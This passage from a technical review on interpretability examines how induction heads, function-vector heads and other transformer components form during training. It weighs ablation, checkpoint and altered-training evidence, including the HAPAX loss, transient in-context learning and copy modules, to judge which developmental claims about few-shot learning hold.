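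A head's label can depend on the test too. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) found that induction heads look like sinks until there is something to copy. On ordinary text, three such heads in GPT-2 small put 79–97% of their attention on the first token. On random sequences followed by an exact copy, induction heads put 84–93% of their attention on the expected token. In Xu's sequences, only A repeats, not the tokens before it. A head that responds to any repetition should still have been active. But a head that had come to require a match of two or three tokens would look like a sink on these sequences, and removing it would do no harm, even if it still copied longer phrases. Testing the dropped heads on longer repeats would show whether this is what happened.

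Each model also comes from a single training run, so the evidence that heads changed in all three is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why a particular head changed.

The evidence supports the claim that the three Pythia heads' own changes helped lower the loss, at least on repeated tokens. It doesn't show that the loss would have stayed high without these heads. Singh and colleagues' networks with a single second-layer head learned their task whichever head they had, and a language model with over a hundred heads has many more that could replace these three.

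### The same algorithm in different heads

An arrangement of heads might persist even if individual heads are replaced. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each of 154 checkpoints, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between heads and MLP layers mattered for a task, then took the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

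One task gives the model a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. The task draws on successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Successor behaviour in the circuit rose when the models learned the task. It later declined, but performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been showing the behaviour but with a larger effect on the output. If so, a score based on the heads' behaviour would fall while the effect of ablating them together stayed the same.

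They also tracked indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to pick the name that occurs only once. Individual attention heads started or stopped performing roles after the model had learned the task, sometimes late in training. But the overall algorithm stayed the same and was similar in models of very different sizes. A researcher who ablates heads at the end of training could therefore be wrong about which heads mattered at an earlier checkpoint and still be right about how the model did the task.

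An algorithm can look more stable when it is described less precisely. "Find the repeated name and copy the other one" would fit many circuits, including some that share no heads or connections. A description of which kind of head feeds which, and whether through queries, keys or values, is easier to prove wrong, so we learn more if it stays true during training. The 80% threshold also allows part of the computation to change outside the circuit.

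Tigges and colleagues also make a developmental claim. They consider it reasonably certain that the relevant heads are responsible for the rise in performance, because these heads contribute most to performance and emerge as it rises or just before. This is good evidence that heads with these roles took part in the rise. But the evidence comes from timing and tests of saved checkpoints, not from training runs in which such heads could not form.

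### First-layer heads that stop acting directly

The same head can also contribute by a different route as training proceeds. In the clamping study, Singh and colleagues measured how much the first-layer heads of their two-layer network contributed directly to the output. They removed the first-layer outputs but kept the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged, so that only the direct route was lost.

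Ablating the heads in the finished network lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, but the same ablation did noticeable damage at checkpoints before the abrupt drop in loss. At those checkpoints, the heads may have followed simple rules, such as raising a label's logit because that label occurred earlier in the sequence. This direct contribution faded as the induction heads formed.

The first layer did not become unimportant. When Singh and colleagues removed its outputs and preserved only the second layer's attention patterns, accuracy fell to 55%. When they preserved only the values, it fell to 11%. Further ablations separated two groups of first-layer heads:

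| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy, patterns preserved | Accuracy, values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mainly determine where the second layer attends, and the other five heads mainly affect what it copies. A curve of the first layer's total ablation effect could hide the change, because the layer matters both before and after the drop. A researcher has to measure the direct route separately to see the change.

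The direct route may have helped with an earlier improvement, since it still lowered the loss when the network went from a uniform guess among five labels (a loss of 1.61) to the guess between two that preceded the abrupt drop. Ablating the route at the end of training would not reveal any such contribution. But Singh and colleagues did not train a network without the direct route, so we don't know whether the second layer could have made the early improvement alone.

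### In-context learning that fades

Sometimes the capability itself disappears while the loss keeps falling. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight image-label pairs followed by one more image to label. Every sequence included three examples of that image's class, and each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the sequence or memorise it.

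To test whether the network had memorised the labels or was reading them from the context, the researchers replaced them with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each test sequence. Memorised labels don't help on this test, so a network can beat 50% accuracy only by using the context. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Most of the runs lasted up to 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

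The fading also occurred in networks of different depths and when token embeddings from a language model replaced the images. Singh and colleagues did not test full language models, and some of their results suggest that the fading would be slower or absent in them. More classes or moderately uneven class frequencies postponed it, and both are properties of natural language. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as the networks were trained.

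In a later study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) identified what replaced in-context learning in a smaller network, a two-layer attention-only transformer given sequences with only two image-label pairs. The final network had memorised which label belongs to which class, but it could give that label only if it occurred somewhere in the sequence, no matter which image it was next to. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

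Swapping the two labels in a sequence showed which strategy was dominant. A network that reads from the context then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. Networks gave the swapped label early in training and the original late in training, with a long period of overlap between the two strategies. During this change, the second-layer heads' attention on swapped sequences also shifted from the label next to the matching image to the memorised one.

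Two experiments on checkpoints suggest that this reversal came from a change in the first layer, not from the second-layer heads learning something new. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved much as before, except in the initial flat period. When they fixed the first layer at its state in one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the later change in strategy did not occur. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, so the second-layer heads were performing the same operation on different input.

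Ablation would not easily reveal such a change. In the final network, cutting the first layer's influence on the second layer's keys lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, and cutting its influence on the values lowered it to 59.3%, where chance is 50%. Removing the previous-token heads during the in-context phase should also severely impair performance, because induction depends on them. A researcher could therefore find the first layer essential at both times and wrongly infer that its role had not changed.

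### Competition and shared parts

Why does in-context learning appear at all if the network later abandons it? Singh and colleagues' answer is that the two strategies compete for the first layer but share the second. They describe this with a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of their vectors, and all targets set to 1, its loss is

$$L = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha\,(ad)^2$$

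Here $a$ stands for the first-layer part of in-context learning and $d$ for the first-layer part of the memory strategy, while $b$ and $c$ are the parts they share. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. The loss is $\mu$ when only the in-context strategy is complete ($abc = 1$ and $d = 0$) and zero when only the memory strategy is complete. In the simulation, $\mu$ is 0.1 and $d$ has eight times as many entries as $a$, which makes $d$ slower to learn. So $a$ grows first, then returns to zero as $d$ replaces it.

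Training interventions support the idea that the two strategies share parts. On data that only in-context learning can solve, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when the researchers fixed its second layer and output matrix at their values from the end of the ordinary run, after the memory strategy had replaced in-context learning. However, the network in the ordinary run had used in-context learning earlier, and its second layer might have kept traces of it.

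They therefore repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained on data that only the memory strategy could solve. In-context learning still developed with weights saved after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences, but not with earlier or later ones. This is much better evidence that the memory strategy produces something that in-context learning can use, but only for a limited time. In-context learning never appeared when the researchers moved networks with a fully formed memory strategy to the ordinary data.

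These experiments support the idea that the shared second-layer parts enabled in-context learning, but they don't show that in-context learning helped the memory strategy form. Since in-context learning developed sooner, it probably made the loss fall earlier. Testing this would require blocking in-context learning in the ordinary run and seeing when the loss fell. Studying the final network wouldn't test this, because that network no longer uses in-context learning.

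### Normalisation that a trained model can do without

Layer normalisation is a different case, because engineers build it in and no training run has to discover it. It is the step that rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} + h$$

Here $m(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $g$ and $h$ are learned vectors that scale and shift the result. Dividing by $s(x)$ keeps the inputs to each layer at a similar size, which helps keep training stable.

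Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models. They replaced the input-dependent scale $s(x)$ with a fixed number, one place at a time, while fine-tuning the model. The loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, rose by only about 0.03. After fine-tuning, the models could therefore do nearly as well without adjusting the scale to each input.

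Removing normalisation with fine-tuning is closer to a lesion followed by recovery than to an ordinary ablation, because the other weights can adapt. The result shows that a model near the original can work without normalisation, but not that the original didn't use it. The other weights may have learned during fine-tuning to keep the residual stream at a suitable scale.

The case supports a weak version of the enabling reading, in which a part helps other parts to learn and later becomes dispensable. Normalisation can be replaced even during training. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with a function that squashes large values instead, and these generally performed as well as normalised ones. The division also has no weights of its own, so its allocated loss change is zero however much it helps. It is present from the first step,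 so there is no moment of formation to compare with a drop in loss.

### One head, a role or an algorithm

When heads exchange roles during training, a developmental claim is ambiguous until the researcher says what counts as the component. "Induction heads" could refer to particular heads, to whichever heads do the copying at a given time, or to any mechanism that predicts the current token will be followed by the same token as the last time it appeared.

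Which heads a researcher ablates depends on whether the target is particular heads, a role or an algorithm. For particular heads, the researcher removes the same heads at every checkpoint, as Xu did with the three in Pythia. For a role, the researcher removes whichever heads hold it at that checkpoint. In Pythia, this did damage both at formation, when the role was held by heads that later dropped out, and at the end, when it was held by the final induction heads. To remove the algorithm, a researcher would also have to find heads that the screen misses, such as the duplicate-token heads in OLMoE if they do belong to the circuit.

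Training interventions also differ in what they target. Singh and colleagues removed particular heads in their single-head runs, whereas Aoyama and Wilcox penalized copying in every head, so another head could not simply take over the role. Their results do not conflict, because they concern different components. Blocking the algorithm would also require preventing every other way of copying.

A claim about a role is usually the most useful for explaining a loss drop, because it still holds if a different head fills that role in the next run. But the role needs careful definition. In the network that lost in-context learning, the second-layer heads attended to a label and copied it throughout training. Defining their role as attending and copying misses a change in whether they found the label by matching images or from memory.

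A component's formation explains less when the component is defined more broadly. If "the algorithm" means anything that copies the token that followed the current token's last occurrence, then the claim that its formation made the model better at copying is nearly circular. The claim is informative only if the definition includes a detail that could have been different, such as the use of two layers or of a previous-token head.

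## A disputed case: induction heads and few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, which they measured as how much lower a model's loss is late in a text than near its start. Other researchers came to regard the heads as the main mechanism behind few-shot learning too. That view can be a developmental claim, that language models acquired few-shot learning because induction heads formed, or an implementation claim, that the heads carry out few-shot tasks in the finished model. Evidence from ablations, checkpoints and altered training runs now bears on both claims, and the results differ between tasks that copying can solve and tasks that it can't.

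### Answers inside and outside the prompt

A few-shot task is extractive if the answer appears in the prompt. For example, each line might list three words, and the model has to repeat the one that names a colour. A task is abstractive if the model has to produce an answer that is not in the prompt, such as the capital of Peru after examples that give the capitals of France and Japan.

Induction heads are less suited to the first kind of task than they appear, and they can help with the second. Picking the colour out of a new list takes more than finding an earlier occurrence of the current token. Copying can also produce correct answers on a supposedly abstractive task if there are few possible answers. One common test asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers, so five solved examples will often include the right one.

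Induction heads could also help with abstractive tasks indirectly. Suppose the prompt is "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:". The colon has occurred twice before, so an induction head at the last colon attends to "Paris" and "Tokyo". Copying either would give the wrong answer, but the head also brings information about them to the final position, where later layers could use it to infer that the task is to name the capital. Whether models depend on this route is an empirical question.

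### Ablating two kinds of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with this average. A head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over tasks. A high score means that the head's output carries information about which task to do.

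Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In a model with 1,024 heads, a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction ranks about 80th, so ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score removes it too.

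Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples per prompt. None of these tasks was among the 26 they had used to score the heads. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. They then repeated the ablations but spared any head that scored in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

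The comparison favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on few-shot answers and chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. A head that uses induction to help with few-shot tasks would tend to have a high function-vector score too, and the second set of ablations would then leave it intact. The results are convincing evidence that where a head attends in random text is a poor predictor of whether it matters for few-shot accuracy, but weaker evidence that induction plays no part in that accuracy.

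*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) found a clear effect of ablating induction heads. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer cut average few-shot accuracy by 19.5% of its original value, compared with 4.0% for random heads. But the study did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, and some of its tasks were extractive, such as choosing a word from a list. The measurements are also noisy. In the smallest model, removing random heads appeared to raise accuracy by 17%.

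### Function-vector heads that began as induction heads

Induction heads might have been a necessary stage in training even if they contribute little to few-shot accuracy in a large finished model. Yin and Steinhardt found that many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training. Their induction scores later fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism that replaces it. Alternatively, they suggest, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because a head with several functions spreads its attention more widely.

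The head histories are correlational evidence for the stepping-stone view, because nobody prevented the induction stage to see whether the function-vector stage would still follow. A head might pass through induction without needing to. Some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so the induction stage is not necessary for every such head, although these heads could still have depended on others that went through it.

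The starting weights are a possible common cause of induction heads and function-vector heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, took the output of an early layer at step 5,000 of training, which contained information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the same network at its random initial weights. The highest prefix-matching score of any head rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads were also among the top five in the finished model. Some heads therefore seem to have a slight tendency towards induction before any training. If that tendency also makes a head more likely to become a function-vector head, the same heads would become induction heads and then function-vector heads even if the first change did not contribute to the second. The link between this tendency and function-vector heads is a conjecture, but the head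 histories alone cannot rule it out. Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training as a test.

### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues tried to do something close to that, but in their first attempts the networks readily developed substitutes. When they penalised prefix matching on random sequences, the model kept copying in ordinary text. The models that Aoyama and Wilcox penalised may have done the same. Applying the penalty to the training text itself lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model still copied by attending one position away from the usual place. When they reset every head whose score passed 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model developed about three times as many induction heads as a normal one.

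They therefore left the heads alone and changed what the loss rewards. Their method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the context. If $U$ is the set of remaining positions, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{HAPAX}} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

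In the sequence A B C A B D, the second B does not count toward the training loss, because the pair A B has already occurred. The model still receives that B as input but is not trained to predict it.

The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with the HAPAX loss, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. At the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the normal one at continuing repeated random sequences. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, against one in the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model was also much less accurate on extractive tasks, such as repeating the first of three words, where it scored 19.1% against the normal model's 94.9%.

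To test whether HAPAX weakened copying merely by giving the model fewer tokens to learn from, the researchers trained a third model whose loss left out the same number of tokens in each passage, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The weaker copying therefore depended on which tokens the loss left out.

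### Accuracy on abstractive tasks

Şahin and colleagues tested 34 abstractive tasks with five solved examples per prompt. The right answer could appear among the examples by chance in the standard version, but they kept it out in a second version.

| Tasks | Normal, standard | HAPAX, standard | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
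| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the standard version, normal copying during training thus adds only about one percentage point to abstractive accuracy. That gain comes from the three classification tasks, where the normal model probably benefited a lot from repeating a label from the examples. On the other 31 tasks, HAPAX averaged higher than the normal model, at 20.4% versus 18.8%. The two models also began to improve at about the same time when the answer was kept out of the examples, so HAPAX did not noticeably delay the ability.

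The lead of 22.1% to 15.1% is less impressive than it looks, because HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. When the current token has occurred before, the next token counts towards the loss only if it differs from every token that followed the current token earlier. An induction head that promotes an earlier continuation is therefore wrong at every position that counts, and the model learns to avoid repetition. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model lowered the logit of the token they would normally copy, compared with two in the normal model.

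A habit of avoiding repetition helps when the experimenter has guaranteed that no earlier answer is right. In the capital cities prompt, a model that avoids whatever followed the earlier colons has ruled out "Paris" and "Tokyo". The comparison is probably fairest on translation and word forms, where keeping the right answer out of the earlier examples made almost no difference. The HAPAX model did better on these as well. Avoiding repetition might still have helped it a little, but could not have supplied the English meaning of a French word. The experiment is good evidence that abstractive few-shot learning can develop with much less copying, but weaker evidence that it develops better that way.

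### What the difference in loss measures

The 2022 study measured in-context learning by the improvement in loss between token 50 and token 500. In the normal run, this measure jumped early in training, as it had in the 2022 study. In the HAPAX run, it never jumped and worsened over training, even though the model was acquiring abstractive tasks at the usual pace. Someone who had only this measure would have concluded that the HAPAX model was failing to learn in context.

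Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure on texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The normal model no longer improved suddenly, and its results did not differ significantly from HAPAX's. The sudden improvement therefore comes mainly from tokens that repeat an earlier pair, which is unsurprising since nearly a third of the training tokens do so.

The ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* support the same conclusion. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, while the pattern for few-shot accuracy was the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the loss measure "token-loss difference" instead of an in-context learning score. Much of the apparent conflict between the 2022 study and later work comes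 from using the same name for both measures. The 2022 evidence was mostly about copying, and it has held up well on that subject.

### How much the HAPAX experiment settles

Someone who believes that induction heads made few-shot learning possible can reply that HAPAX only weakened the heads. About a third of the normal copying accuracy survived, and one head still matched prefixes strongly. In the clamping study by Singh and colleagues, a single second-layer head was enough for a small network to learn its whole task. Abstractive learning might also need only a little induction early in training.

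A stricter version of HAPAX provides unclear evidence on this. It also ignored pairs of tokens that resembled earlier ones, such as the same word with and without a leading space. Copying fell by 89%, but abstractive accuracy fell too, to 10.9% on the standard version of the test and 12.8% with the answer kept out. This could mean that the remaining induction had been important, but the stricter rule excluded 52.5% of the training tokens, and Şahin and colleagues warn that these included useful material unrelated to copying. Translation still improved, from 4.3% in the normal model to 7.9%. A control that ignored 52.5% of tokens at random would help separate the two explanations.

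The main results also come from one random seed, and the reported uncertainty covers the choice of test questions but not differences between training runs. The researchers also trained two more pairs of models with other seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format. In both pairs, the normal model had eight or nine strong induction heads and the HAPAX model had one or two, and abstractive accuracy again rose at similar times. In a pair with 2.8 billion parameters, the normal model scored 23.0% and the HAPAX model scored 25.2% in the standard version. The finding is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of seed, although a difference as small as one percentage point could be.

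The objection I would expect to last longest concerns the intervention itself.

HAPAX changed the training signal as well as the induction heads. A model that can't reduce its loss by predicting repeated pairs may put more of its capacity into other predictions, including those that help with abstractive tasks. If so, the resulting gain might have hidden real harm from losing the induction heads. The random-mask control doesn't address this, because it stopped after 5,000 steps and was designed to explain the loss of copying.

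The two networks also reach similar accuracy in different ways. In the normal model, ablating the two strongest previous-token heads brought few-shot accuracy close to zero. In the HAPAX models, the same kind of ablation reduced accuracy less. Function-vector heads formed in the HAPAX model too, and ablating them reduced its abstractive accuracy. This suggests that function-vector heads can develop without a normal set of strong induction heads. In the normal run, they may well have used what the induction heads had already learned, and the HAPAX result does not rule this out.

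### Choosing data that builds induction heads

Other researchers have tried to change the heads through the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates how much each training sample $z$ contributes to a particular head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the token it should copy, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. All three concern only the head's own weights. A positive score means giving the sample more weight should strengthen the head's copying.

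The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of a few repeated characters. The researchers retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, and ignored or duplicated up to 10% of the samples during the period when induction heads form. Ignoring the high-scoring samples slowed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same to random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way.

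In-context learning changed along with the heads, which the researchers present as direct causal evidence of a link. But they measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text, as the loss at token 500 minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. Given the HAPAX findings about this kind of measure, the result mainly concerns copying. Repetitive samples could also teach a network to exploit repetition through components other than the chosen heads, and the researchers acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. The experiment supports the claim that induction heads make the improvement on repeated text happen earlier, but it has little bearing on abstractive tasks.

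Sabry and Belz tested few-shot accuracy after adding material for induction heads to learn from. They inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At first, a snippet came before about half of the ordinary passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size had the same training budget. On 14 standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, the results were comparable at 130 and 500 million parameters, but at 1 billion the model trained only on ordinary text was clearly better.

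At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, but did not reliably improve few-shot learning. At 1 billion parameters, the model without snippets had the stronger induction heads, so its better accuracy does not show that more induction fails to help. The snippets also displaced natural text and made the models worse at predicting it, which could have cancelled a benefit.

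Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy less in models trained with snippets than in models trained without them. At 1 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 14.5% in the model trained with forward-copying snippets and by 19.5% in the model trained on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets recruited extra heads that served as backups. They distinguish between making a mechanism appear and making the model rely on it, and a higher induction score is evidence only that the mechanism appeared.

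### Giving the model another way to copy

If induction heads form because copying is useful, a network that can already copy by other means should need fewer of them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built such networks by adding a copying module next to the final matrix that produces the logits. The module spreads its attention weights $\alpha$ over earlier positions $\tau$ and gives each token the total weight on the positions where it occurs. The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

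$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau = v} \alpha(\tau)$$

The network computes $\lambda$, the share given to copying, at each position. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, the ordinary prediction gives "Mary" a probability of 0.1, and the module puts 0.8 of its attention on earlier occurrences of "Mary". The final probability is then 0.45. The researchers trained the module with the usual loss and no explicit signal for when to copy.

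Models with the module relied on fewer induction heads in the rest of the network, and Godey and Artzi suggest that the module took over part of their role. With the module, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the few-shot part of a long-prompt benchmark rose from 20.7 to 28.3. A model can therefore get better at few-shot tasks while depending less on induction heads.

That is not evidence that few-shot learning can work without copying, since these models copy better than ordinary ones. HAPAX reduced copying itself, whereas the module supplied a substitute for some of the heads that copy. The improvement may not come from copying alone, because the models predicted tokens better even when they barely used the module. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to training, where the final matrix compresses the gradient before it reaches the rest of the network and the module gives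 the gradient a second, less compressed route.

### Combining pieces from the prompt

Some tasks fall between copying and abstraction, because the prompt contains every part of the answer but not the whole. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, made up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many". Each prompt defined the four endings, showed three of the four combinations on invented words, and asked for the missing one. A model could combine the right two endings, or wrongly copy an ending from the most similar example. Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model combined the endings.

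In checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, the researchers blocked attention to different parts of the prompt to see which part determined the answer. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, the word in the question came to influence the answer more than the misleading example did. Accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the missing form without being offered choices at about 3.6 trillion. In the models that Xu followed, the first induction heads appeared within about 20 billion tokens. If OLMo-2-7B is similar, it could copy long before it gained this ability, so the formation of the heads cannot by itself explain when the ability appeared.

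Yang and colleagues continued training a 360-million-parameter model while penalising attention to the misleading ending in ten heads that favoured the copied answer. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the missing form, so the heads had not simply been suppressing a skill that the model already had. Models did learn to write the form when trained on synthetic documents containing definitions of endings followed by prompts for them. The copying heads had formed before the penalty began, so the penalty experiment does not show whether they had helped the model reach that point.

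### The claims that survive

For copying, both the ablation claim and the developmental claim hold with qualifications. Ablations show that induction heads do much of the copying in trained models, with help from redundant heads. The early jump in the token-loss difference depends on the model learning to copy, and it disappears when HAPAX removes the training incentive to copy. This is partly a consequence of the method, because HAPAX does not train the model to predict the repeated tokens. But changing the training data so that the heads form earlier or later also shifts the timing of the jump, as does the smeared-key architecture. The developmental claim is better supported for heads defined by their copying function than for heads defined by the textbook attention pattern, since the model with penalised attention learned to copy from a neighbouring position instead.

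For abstractive tasks, the implementation claim is weak in models with more than a billion parameters, where function-vector heads matter far more than heads that only do induction. The strong developmental claim, that models acquire these tasks only after the usual abrupt formation of induction heads, is probably false at the sizes that HAPAX covered. Some induction may still be necessary, or induction heads may have helped to build function-vector heads in normal runs even though most induction heads are not required. Testing whether some induction is necessary would require a model that cannot copy at all, in random sequences or in ordinary text, trained for long enough to acquire abstractive tasks and compared over several seeds with a control that loses an equal amount of other training signal.
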